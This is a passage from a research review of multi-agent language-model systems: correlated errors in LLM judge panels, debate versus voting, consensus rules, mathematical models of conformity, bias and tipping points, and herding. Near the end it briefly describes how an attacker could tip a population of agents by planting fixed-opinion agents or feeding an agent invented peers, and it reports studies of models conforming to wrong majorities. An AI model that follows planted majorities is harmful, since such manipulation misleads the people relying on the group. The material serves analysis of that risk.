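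Now suppose the agents always get a fifth of the questions right and guess between two answers on the rest. Their overall accuracy is again 60% and φ is again one-sixth, so the ceiling is still six effective voters. But this group scores 60% at any size, no better than one agent. To find out how accurate a panel is, a designer still has to test it on questions with known answers.

### Nine judges with two votes

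Developers often use a panel of models to grade other models' output, believing that models from different companies make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that belief with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

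The correlation between two models' errors (φ) averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent voters. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

To estimate how independent judges would score, Kohli measured how often each model mistook one label for another, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, somewhat or a lot. Kohli then simulated a panel by drawing each model's vote independently from those rates. The simulated judges were individually as accurate as the real ones, but their majority was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real panel and 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. Differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the simulated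 and real panels, or 14% when Kohli sorted the items into ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it looks. The nine models gave the same label on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges of this quality would be wrong in about one in 5,000 such cases. If a designer accepted this panel's unanimous verdicts without review, about one in eleven of the accepted labels would be wrong.

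Better weighting of the votes hardly helped. Giving accurate models more weight raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights were calculated using correct answers that a designer would not normally have. Estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement lowered the score to 70.7%, probably because judges that make the same errors agree with one another and so appear reliable. A third method, borrowed from investment theory, gives more weight to judges whose errors differ. It closed a fifth of the gap on one set of questions but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

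Kohli repeated the test on three more sets of questions and found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective voters each time. The best single model beat the panel on all three, by 2.5 to 6.5 points, though identifying that model also requires knowing the answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from the original panel raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

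Disputed labels in the answer key cannot be the main reason the panel had so few effective voters. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so the answer key for those items, the most common label, may be more a preference than a fact. But the panel had only 2.67 effective voters on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on a task with fixed correct answers.

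### How widely models share their errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models. They used 349 from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, all answering multiple-choice exam questions, plus 20 that rated job applicants. For exam questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Each question on the smaller leaderboard had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, errors matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

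Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

This suggests that better models may not solve the problem, but part of the pattern may come from mistakes in the exams. If the answer key is wrong, two strong models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will record a shared error. This would happen much less often with weak models.

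More recent results are similar. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses.

Examining agents' reasoning can sometimes identify a lone correct agent, which counting their answers cannot do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that finds the steps at which the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model judge which branch has the better evidence. They trained the judging model not to favour the branch with more supporters. Across four ways of organising the agents, the system beat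 majority voting by about 3.2 points on average. Where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, it recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on one set of mathematics problems and 82% on another. However, the agents were all small models, and a judge prone to the same errors as the agents would not help.

Models' errors can also be almost perfectly correlated. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily recommendations on 24 large American stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. The models did not communicate, yet when all three gave a recommendation on the same stock, they unanimously advised buying more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters would have been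 right 64.9% of the time. Stock picking is an extreme case, because models that nearly always recommend buying will nearly always be wrong together when a price falls.

### Varied models and layered votes

Choosing one model from each company does not make the models' errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation φ averaged about 0.44 for models of the same family and 0.39 for models of different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families had only 1.93 effective voters, fewer than the full panel had, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

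Choosing agents only for their diversity can also backfire. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) recounts an older finding from machine learning that the most diverse group need not be the most accurate, because each member's accuracy also matters. For example, replacing a typical member of Kohli's panel with an agent that guesses at random would raise the effective number of votes from 2.18 to about 2.6, even though the agent's votes carry no information. The number rises because random errors don't correlate with the other members' errors. Kohli calculates that halving φ without losing accuracy would give nine judges 3.5 effective votes and close about half the gap, but leaves open how to do this.

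Layered voting keeps the same models but changes how their votes are combined. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examines a vote within each family of models followed by a vote between families. Suppose a panel has five models from one family and one model from each of four other families. The five always agree, the families err independently, and each family is right 70% of the time. In a plain majority vote, the five decide every outcome, so the panel is right 70% of the time. If each family has one vote, the panel has five independent voters, and their majority is right about 84% of the time.

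The gain comes from removing the large family's surplus votes, so it disappears when the families are equal in size. It will also be small when models from different families make similar errors, as Kohli's models did.

Voting in layers can do harm when no large family needs restraining, because it lets a minority win. With nine voters in three groups of three, four votes can win if two groups have two each. If the nine voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, layering lowers the chance of a correct decision from about 73% under a simple majority vote to 72%.

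But layers of voters can solve some problems that a single vote cannot. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026) studied this in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, using a mathematical model with about 10,000 very simple voters, none of them language models. Each voter sees one fact about a case and gives an opinion in proportion to it. Adding up these opinions works when each fact always counts the same way, for or against an answer, but fails when the meaning of one fact depends on another.

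Suppose a machine needs repair if exactly one of its two warning lights is on, because both come on together during a routine test. If each light counts towards repair, two lights count for more than one, and no choice of weights fixes this. Three groups of voters can solve the problem:

- One group votes for repair only when the left light is on and the right light is off.
- Another votes for repair only when the right light is on and the left light is off.
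- The remaining group always votes for repair.

With exactly one light on, two of the three groups vote for repair. With both lights on or both off, only one does.

In Wang and colleagues' model, voters learned by copying better-rewarded members of their own group. Layers helped on these problems only when the reward went to voters whose opinion could have tipped their group's verdict. When the model rewarded voters regardless of whether they could have tipped it, two layers did no better than chance. With the reward limited to voters who could have, 101 groups reached 92 to 97% accuracy on four test problems with two facts each. On a harder problem with six facts, the best two-layer arrangement reached 57%, the best with three layers 87%, and the best with four 90%.

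An intermediate number of groups worked best on problems where the facts interact. A few large groups have varied members but produce few verdicts to combine, while many tiny groups each have too little variety. Where the facts add up independently, one undivided group worked best.

This only partly applies to AI agents, because a language model that can see both warning lights can handle the exception by itself. Layers are more promising when each agent sees only part of the case, but even then the agents have to be sorted into groups that learn different jobs.

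### Discussion before the vote

Discussion might improve on voting alone if agents with good reasons for their answers persuade those without. Choi and colleagues tested this with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. Each agent answered, read some or all of the other answers and revised its own, for two, three or five rounds. The group then took a majority vote, which the researchers compared with a vote on the agents' first answers.

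| Average accuracy | One agent | Best debate variant | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.769 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.724 |

The best debates scored higher than a single agent but lower than the simpler vote. Exceptions included a medical exam on which Qwen's best debates scored 0.816 and its vote 0.794. With a larger Qwen model, and with GPT-4, the best debates and the vote scored nearly the same.

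Some earlier evidence in favour of debate may reflect how researchers extracted the agents' answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% when answers were extracted with a program from an earlier study. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

Their explanation for the weakness of debate is a mathematical model of how agents change their minds:

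1. An agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total. An agent with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one is right 60% of the time. (Formally, the weights define a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities before drawing its answer from those.)
2. All the agents answer at once, and each counts the answers it sees, including its own.
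3. Each agent adds these counts to its weights. If four of five agents gave the correct answer, weights of 3 and 2 become 7 and 3, and the belief in the correct answer rises to 70%. If only one did, they become 4 and 6, and the belief falls to 40%.

On average, the belief does not change. Five agents who are each right with probability 0.6 give three correct answers on average, so the expected weight on the correct answer is 3 + 3 = 6 out of 10, or 60% again. In general, if an agent has a total weight of *W* and sees *N* answers, each correct with probability *p*, its expected new belief is (*Wp* + *Np*) / (*W* + *N*) = *p*. Mathematicians call a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value a martingale. A particular debate can still move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but the expected change is zero.

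The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. This is true of identical copies that all read one another's answers. It can fail if the copies are arranged in a line and read only their neighbours' answers, because they then develop different beliefs.

Debate can make the vote worse even when the average belief stays steady, as the model implies for the five-agent example. Before the debate, the agents err independently, and their majority is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, they have all read the same five answers, so a misleading set of answers affects all of them. Majority accuracy falls to 66.7%, averaged over every possible set of answers. Their φ rises from 0 to 0.05, making the five agents equivalent to 4.2 independent voters. If agents speak in turn, later ones can also copy earlier ones, which is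 another source of shared error.

The measured results fit the martingale model only roughly. Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of individual agents as essentially flat from round to round. Qwen's average did stay at 80% on the medical exam, but on formal logic it fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds, so debate did some harm there that the martingale model does not explain.

The result also assumes equal-weight updating, in which every answer an agent reads adds the same amount to its weights. This assumption fails when correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones, and some experiments have found that agents with correct answers do influence others more. If a correct answer added 1.5 and a wrong one added 1, a round with three correct answers and two wrong ones would change weights of 3 and 2 to 7.5 and 4. The agent's belief in the correct answer would rise from 60%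 to 65%, so debate would tend to help.

Choi and colleagues tried an extreme version in which an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 0.71 to 0.83, but the method requires knowing the answer in advance. Two practical versions, which steered agents towards the previous round's majority, reached about 0.76 at best, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than the plain vote.

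### Voting or talking until agreement

Instead of voting, a group can also keep talking until enough members agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, which required more than half, more than two-thirds or all of the agents to agree. Three agents running on Llama 3 8B discussed each question. Under the consensus rules, they took turns revising a shared answer and needed 1.4 rounds on average. Under the voting rules, they talked for at least three rounds and then voted on their separate answers.

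On average, voting scored 13.2 points higher than consensus on reasoning tasks and 2.8 points lower on knowledge tasks. The researchers suggest that voting lets a group explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes the agents check one another's facts. These averages exclude approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision. On one exam, the agents approved so many answers that 59% of the discussions ended without a winner.

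Voting's average advantage on reasoning tasks came almost entirely from two of the three tests. On murder-mystery puzzles, the small model scored 55% with voting and 28% with consensus, but the researchers attributed this partly to its failure to follow the instructions for consensus. The larger Llama 3 70B scored 60% with voting and 61% with consensus, while a single agent reasoning step by step scored 67%. Voting kept a large lead with the larger model only on a reading test, by 70% to 56%. Even on that test, the small model did better with consensus on questions that the text does not answer. Most of the other differences shrank or reversed with the larger model, so the type of task alone is not enough to choose between voting and consensus.

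Kaesberg and colleagues also varied how much the agents talked before voting on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds of discussion and rise slightly with more agents. Having each agent draft its own answer before reading any others raised accuracy by about three points. Letting agents see only one another's answers from the previous round, with no further conversation, raised it by about seven. Both changes also made the agents' answers more varied, which fits the idea that discussion makes agents less independent.

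### Discussion without a correct answer

Many group decisions have no correct answer to check against. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated, including climate policy and health care. The study used 1,980 runs with five agents each, in 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 1,320 runs, the agents completed a survey, held a two-round discussion, and completed the survey again. In the other 660, they completed the survey twice without discussion, to show how much their answers changed anyway.

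The agents' discussions were procedurally about as good as people's. They scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll.

To measure what the discussions achieved, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policies. For each pair of participants, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are. The score falls when two people rate the considerations alike but rank the policies in opposite orders, or when they rank the policies alike but rate the considerations very differently. Participants who disagree sharply can still score well if they disagree about the policies about as much as they disagree about the considerations.

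Human assemblies gained 0.099 on this index. The agents gained 0.029 when their instructions explained what good deliberation involves, and less when the instructions were more basic. The 95% interval for the 0.029 gain includes zero. The agents did best on a practical local question about a bridge in Fremantle, where they gained about 0.24. Their scores fell on some ethically contested topics, such as Swiss health care reform and begging in Uppsala.

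Before discussion, the agents' survey answers were also only about a third as far apart as the human participants' answers. Groups that mixed model families were more varied, but still only about half as varied as the human groups. Human participants moved closer together during discussion, while the agents stayed about where they were or moved slightly apart. A small gain might therefore mean only that the agents had little disagreement to resolve.

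Flechtner tested that possibility in 60 more discussions, covering three topics and two models. Each agent received a profile of values based on the survey answers of real participants. The groups began with more varied views than human assemblies, but their scores on the index still did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, but their policy rankings did not converge. In human assemblies on the same topics, agreement grew on both, and more so on the policies.

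## Conformity to a visible majority

When agents discuss a question, each one reads the others' arguments and sees roughly how many are on each side. An agent that changes its answer may have been convinced by the arguments or may have joined the larger side because it was larger. *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) isolates the effect of the majority by removing the arguments. Agents saw only a list of the others' current opinions, each either "k" or "z", so they had no reason to prefer one letter over the other.

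The experiment measures conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt the position it sees most others holding. It runs as follows:

1. Half of the agents start with one opinion and half with the other.
2. A program picks one agent at random and gives it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the opinion each holds now. The list leaves out the agent's own opinion, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier turns.
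3. The agent replies with the opinion it wants to support, which replaces its old one.
4. The program repeats this until everyone agrees or each agent has chosen about ten times.

The agents had no instructions to agree. Models are slightly more likely to choose some letters than others, so the program swapped the two letters at random to cancel out this bias. Swapping does not work with "yes" and "no", because the models' bias toward "yes" is too strong.

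With 50 agents, groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo agreed unanimously in all 20 runs. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Groups running on Llama 3 70B came close to agreement but ran out of time. In another test, 150 Llama agents split into groups whenever they failed to agree, and each new group tried again. The large groups kept splitting, while the small ones stayed together, and a group of 25 agreed quickly.

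### Why a majority grows or fades

The collective opinion *m* records how far the group leans to one side. If *N*_A agents hold opinion A and *N*_B hold opinion B, out of *N* in total,

*m* = (*N*_A − *N*_B) / *N*

An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1. With 30 agents on A and 20 on B, *m* is 0.2.

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how often an agent chose A at each value of *m*. For nine of the ten models, the results roughly followed one S-shaped curve:

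P(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority it sees, and it is the only number that differs between models. Suppose 60% of the group holds A. An agent with β = 0 ignores the majority and picks A half the time. With β = 1 it picks A 59.9% of the time, with β = 2 about 69%, and with β = 4 about 83%. The tenth model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did not fit the curve and sometimes went against narrow majorities.

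The figure for β = 1 shows why that value is the dividing line. Each new choice replaces an old opinion, so support for A grows only if members pick A at a higher rate than the group's current level of support. At β = 1, members of a group that is 60% in favour pick A 59.9% of the time, so the group slowly drifts back to an even split.

The share of agents on A is (1 + *m*)/2, and the chance that the next agent picks A is [1 + tanh(β*m*)]/2. A majority for A therefore grows if tanh(β*m*) is greater than *m*. When *m* is small, tanh(β*m*) is almost exactly β*m*, so a small majority grows only if β is greater than 1. Every accidental lead fades when β is less than 1, but when β is greater than 1 an even split is unstable and chance decides which side wins.

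Growth stops when *m* = tanh(β*m*), which gives a split of about 83% to 17% at β = 1.2 and about 98% to 2% at β = 2. Physicists call these equations the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

### How large a group can agree

A β above 1 is not enough for unanimity, because a few agents will keep choosing the minority option. In a unanimous group, an agent dissents with probability of about e^(−2β), so *N* choices produce about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters. That number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln *N*. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold more carefully from the size of the random fluctuations. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice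 never become unanimous.

For most of the models, β also fell as the group grew. The critical group size, where the falling β meets the rising threshold, was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these figures with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can keep up about 200 personal relationships. The comparison is loose because these agents only read a list of letters, while people hold groups together through language, institutions and shared goals, as ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* points out. The critical size also limits only unanimity, so larger groups can still form majorities. A thousand agents with β = 2 would almost never be unanimous, but about 98% of them would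 agree, which is enough for most purposes. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that "majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself."

The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones behave differently. In their 2026 study of misalignment, De Marzo and colleagues varied the group size from 20 to 500 for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. The majority force stayed level or rose as the groups grew, instead of falling as it had in the earlier models. Larger models also tended to have a higher β than smaller ones from the same family, but researchers disagree about whether more capable models conform more in general.

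### A limit on agreement or on reading?

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) explains the critical group size differently. The response curve depends on the proportions in the list, not its length, so a majority will form in a group of any size as long as β stays above 1. A size limit can appear only if β falls as the list gets longer. Itkin attributes that fall to agents reading long lists poorly and missing narrow majorities.

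To test this, Itkin gave the original prompt to six models. When three-quarters of the list held one opinion, the agents followed it every time, however long the list was. Their response to narrow majorities weakened as the list grew, but only in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 responded to even narrow majorities at every length. When Itkin added a line to GPT-4o's prompt giving the number of agents on each side, its response no longer weakened with length.

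De Marzo and colleagues had already tested whether counting ability alone explained their result by asking the models for the most frequent letter in a sequence, with no mention of friends or opinions. On nearly even lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, GPT-4o 76% and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the majority even in a group of 20. They concluded that the social wording mattered and that counting ability could not explain the results. Itkin's control partly supports them, because GPT-4o did no worse on long lists when asked only which opinion was more common.

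These results are compatible if GPT-4o can find the majority when asked for it but does not work it out when asked to choose an opinion to support. That would explain why supplying the count removed the limit. The extra line may instead have drawn attention to the majority, a possibility Itkin did not test separately. Either way, a designer can make agents like these more conformist by displaying a running tally. Hiding the tally would do little to reduce conformity in a model such as Opus 4.8, which picks up the majority from the list anyway.

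The two sets of group sizes are not comparable because they define the limit differently. Itkin puts it where β falls to 1, the point at which no majority forms, and gets about 900 for GPT-4o instead of 80. A DeepSeek model's β stayed at about 1.9 at every length, so it has no limit by Itkin's definition, but by the original definition its limit is about 45 agents, because ½ ln 45 is 1.9. Larger groups would settle at about 97% agreement without becoming unanimous. Itkin also misquotes the earlier results, giving Llama 3's limit as 50 and listing GPT-4o's as unreported.

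### When agents have a preference of their own

Agents seldom have to choose between meaningless letters. In their 2026 study, De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of real positions, from open or closed borders to pizza or pasta, and nine models. The procedure was otherwise nearly the same, and the response curve needed one more number:

P(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

The new number, *h*, is the agent's individual bias, measured on the same scale as *m*. It is positive if the agent leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. When the group is evenly split, an agent with *h* = 0.2 behaves as an unbiased agent would if 60% of the group held A. The researchers estimated *h* from choices agents made while they could see the list, so it may differ from the bias the same agent would show without seeing anyone else's opinion.

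Bias and conformity conflict when the agents favour A but most of them currently hold B. The table shows this case for β = 2. Support for A grows when the chance that the next agent picks A is higher than the share of agents that already hold it.

| Agents now on A | Chance next agent picks A, *h* = 0.2 | Chance next agent picks A, *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 11.9% |
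| 15% | 11.9% | 16.8% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 23.1% |
| 30% | 31.0% | 40.1% |

A population that starts at *m* = −0.9 has 5% of its agents on A. With *h* = 0.2, support for A rises to about 6% and stops, although every agent leans towards A. Support would have to reach about 29% before it could grow on its own. With *h* = 0.3 there is no such threshold, and support grows until more than 99% of the agents hold A.

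Somewhere between those two values is the weakest bias that frees the population. To find it, note that the population gets stuck wherever new choices exactly match the current split, so that *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]. On a graph, these are the points where the curve tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] crosses the straight line *m*. Increasing *h* lifts the curve at every point, until on the B side it only just touches the line. Any further increase removes the sticking point. Where they touch, the curve and the line have the same slope and the same height:

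1. The slope of the line is 1, so the slope of the curve, β(1 − tanh²[β(*m* + *h*)]), must also be 1.
2. The heights are equal, so *m* can replace the tanh. This gives β(1 − *m*²) = 1, and on the B side *m* = −√(1 − 1/β).
3. Undoing the tanh in *m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] gives *h* = artanh(*m*)/β − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of *m* from the second step gives the boundary:

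*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so *h*_c = 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. This is why the population stayed stuck at a bias of 0.2 but not at 0.3. Overcoming stronger conformity takes a stronger bias, with *h*_c rising from 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3. At β = 1 or below, no population gets stuck.

The trapping region covers every combination of β above 1 and a bias, in either direction, weaker than *h*_c. De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped states metastable, meaning that they last a very long time but not strictly forever, because a rare run of unlikely choices could still free a finite group.

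More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The researchers ran Gemini and ChatGPT with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures may not apply to agents that reason before answering.

They checked the boundary by simulating 20 randomly chosen pairs for each model, ten times each. Every run began with 95% of the agents on the side their model disfavoured. Populations inside the region mostly stayed on that side, while those outside it moved back to the side they favoured.

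Gemma's choice between gender self-identification and biological sex classification is inside the region, which explains why a large enough initial majority for biological sex classification could hold. Groups of 50 that started with only 35 agents in favour of it went either way. Gemma's choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels is outside the region, and its groups returned to renewable energy whatever the initial split. The outcome depends on the model as well as the topic, since groups running on Llama 3.1 8B moved towards self-identification on the gender question whatever the initial split. Five wordings of the prompt all produced the same S-shaped curve, but β and *h* shifted enough that a pair of positions could be inside the region under one wording and outside it under another.

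### Tipping points and collective memory

A population that starts on its favoured side can still be pushed to the other side and stay there. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a population of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents switched to that side and remained there after the researchers removed the 35. On the energy question, even 225 agents with fixed opinions had only a temporary effect.

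The ordinary agents could not remember the newcomers, whose influence remained only in the list of current opinions that each agent kept reading and conforming to. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective memory. Two populations with identical members and instructions can hold opposite positions because their histories differ.

The tipping point is the number of fixed-opinion agents at which the old position stops being stable. Let *z* be the number of fixed agents for each ordinary one, and let *s* be 1 if they support A and −1 if they support B. An ordinary agent responds to the average opinion of everyone it sees, fixed agents included. If that average is *M*, the ordinary agents settle where

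(1 + *z*)*M* = tanh[β(*M* + *h*)] + *zs*

The old position disappears when the two sides of this equation, drawn as graphs, only just touch. Setting their slopes equal gives the tipping point:

*z*_c = β(1 − tanh²[β(*M*_c + *h*)]) − 1

Here *M*_c is the value of *M* at which they touch, which a computer finds by solving both equations together.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2 again, the formula gives a *z*_c of about 0.40 for a population of 50 that is almost entirely on A, its favoured side. Adding 20 fixed agents that support B (29% of the combined group) is therefore enough to make the population switch, and it stays on B after they leave. Switching it back takes only three fixed agents that support A, because the population's own bias towards A lowers *z*_c to about 0.04. A designer who notices the switch could therefore reverse it easily, but it is hard to notice because each agent still leans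 towards A and may say so when questioned alone.

To measure tipping points, the researchers gradually raised and lowered the number of fixed agents, using up to 30 on either side in populations with 50 ordinary agents. On average, the populations switched close to where the formula predicted, and in some cases fewer than 10% fixed agents were enough to cause the switch. The sweeps could not locate any tipping point above *z* = 0.6, so they don't show how resistant the most stable populations are. The sweeps were also quick. If each step was one agent's choice, as in the rest of the study, agents chose only about once between settings, and part of the apparent memory could be delay. The experiment that removed all the fixed agents is better evidence that the change lasts.

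In De Marzo and colleagues' formula, the tipping point *z*_c for agents with no bias rises with conformity strength β, from 0.035 at β = 1.2 to 0.19 at β = 2 and 0.32 at β = 3. This conflicts with their association of the lowest tipping points with opinion pairs deep inside the trapping region. Strong conformity makes a population hard to move in any direction, whether by attackers or by its own members' preferences. A handful of agents can tip a population only if it conforms slightly more than agreement requires, or if an earlier push left it on the side its members disfavour.

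An attacker may not need to add many agents, because each agent responds to the majority it sees. A few accounts that post constantly could look like a crowd. Someone with access to an agent's input could also show it a list of invented peers.

### Does individual alignment guarantee anything?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent does not guarantee a safe group. Strictly speaking, this is right, since the same group of 50 agents could end up on either side depending on where it started. One agent's answer when asked alone could not have revealed which side the group would end up on.

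But tests of single agents are still informative. The researchers obtained β and *h* from individual choices, and those two numbers predicted which populations would stay stuck. A single-agent test fails if it never shows the agent a majority against its position. In this theory, a strong enough preference protects the group, because no trap exists when the bias exceeds *h*_c. About 70% of ChatGPT's opinion pairs were outside the trapping region.

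The simulations also began with the lopsided majorities already in place. From an even start, populations generally went to the side they favoured, so the results show that groups can be trapped but not how often they would be. Some groups will inherit a lopsided majority, as in ScienceAlert's example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code they are working on.

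Four simplifications may limit how far the conclusion generalizes. The agents saw only bare labels, had no memory, were all copies of one model and could see all the other agents.

An agent given only two labels has little to go on besides its own leaning and the opinions of others, so the set-up probably makes conformity look stronger than it would be where there is evidence to consider. Tests on questions with a right answer give mixed results. Most of them adapt a 1950s experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people misjudged the length of a line because everyone else in the room had. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity to a unanimous wrong majority in two Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform when the prompt named the experiment.

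By contrast, Dolan describes a study by Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia in which models that were always right on their own often gave the wrong answer after reading that others had. They did so more readily when the others were called "scientists" or "judges" than when they were called "kids" or "chatbots". *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) may help explain the disagreement. All the models tested conformed, but mainly towards answers close to their own, and hardly at all towards distant ones. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. An agent that would never accept a plainly wrong answer might therefore still reach it through small, plausible steps.

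Agents that exchange full answers can also drift together. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents discuss which stocks to buy. At low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, a modest leaning towards American companies became a firm consensus within one or two rounds. Groups at higher temperatures were more resistant. This extends only part of the theory to a realistic task, because the groups strengthened a bias they already had, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' trapped populations settled against theirs.

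Agents that remembered their earlier opinions might stick to them, which would make a population harder to tip and harder to bring back afterwards. Agents that remembered why they had changed sides might change back on learning that the 35 newcomers were planted. Neither study tested the effects of memory, so the tipping points apply only to agents that decide afresh each time.

Copies of one model all have the same β and *h*, which is why the switch is so abrupt. Okawa found that mixed groups change more gradually, so they may have no sharp tipping point to guard against. Mixing models would do less to remove the bias, because when De Marzo and colleagues compared *h* across their nine models, most pairs leaned the same way on the same topics, especially pairs from the same family.

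Real agents rarely see every other agent's answer, and the effect of this restricted view is the hardest of the four to predict. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a grid where each saw only its four neighbours' answers, "yes" or "no". In three small models, bias far outweighed conformity. At the lowest temperature, the fitted values for Llama 3.1 8B imply that an agent would say "yes" about 94% of the time even if all four neighbours said "no", so a group of such agents can't get stuck on the answer it is biased against. However, De Marzo and colleagues had avoided the labels "yes" and "no" because models are so biased between them, so the labels may matter more here than the restricted view.

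Partial visibility can also make a population much easier to tip. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing the naming game on networks, with choices based on the measured behaviour of four models. The agents all started with the same one of two words, and the researchers added fixed agents that always used the other. On the network with the most uneven connections, the typical share of fixed agents needed to overturn the agreement was 16% when they were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest connections and 3% when they had the most. For most of the models, populations on networks were also easier to tip than those in which any agent could meet any other. A test in which every agent sees every other can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

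## Herding when agents act one after another

In the opinion experiments, agents could change sides many times, but many systems give each agent only one turn. For example, a coding agent may choose a software library after seeing which ones earlier agents chose, or a reviewing agent may score a proposal after seeing earlier scores. An agent herds when it follows those earlier choices instead of its own judgement. Order matters more here than for conformity, because the first few agents have nobody to follow and all later agents see what they did.

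### How a cascade starts

Agents can herd even when they reason perfectly. Abhijit Banerjee showed this in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper the same year. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out a simple version of the theory.

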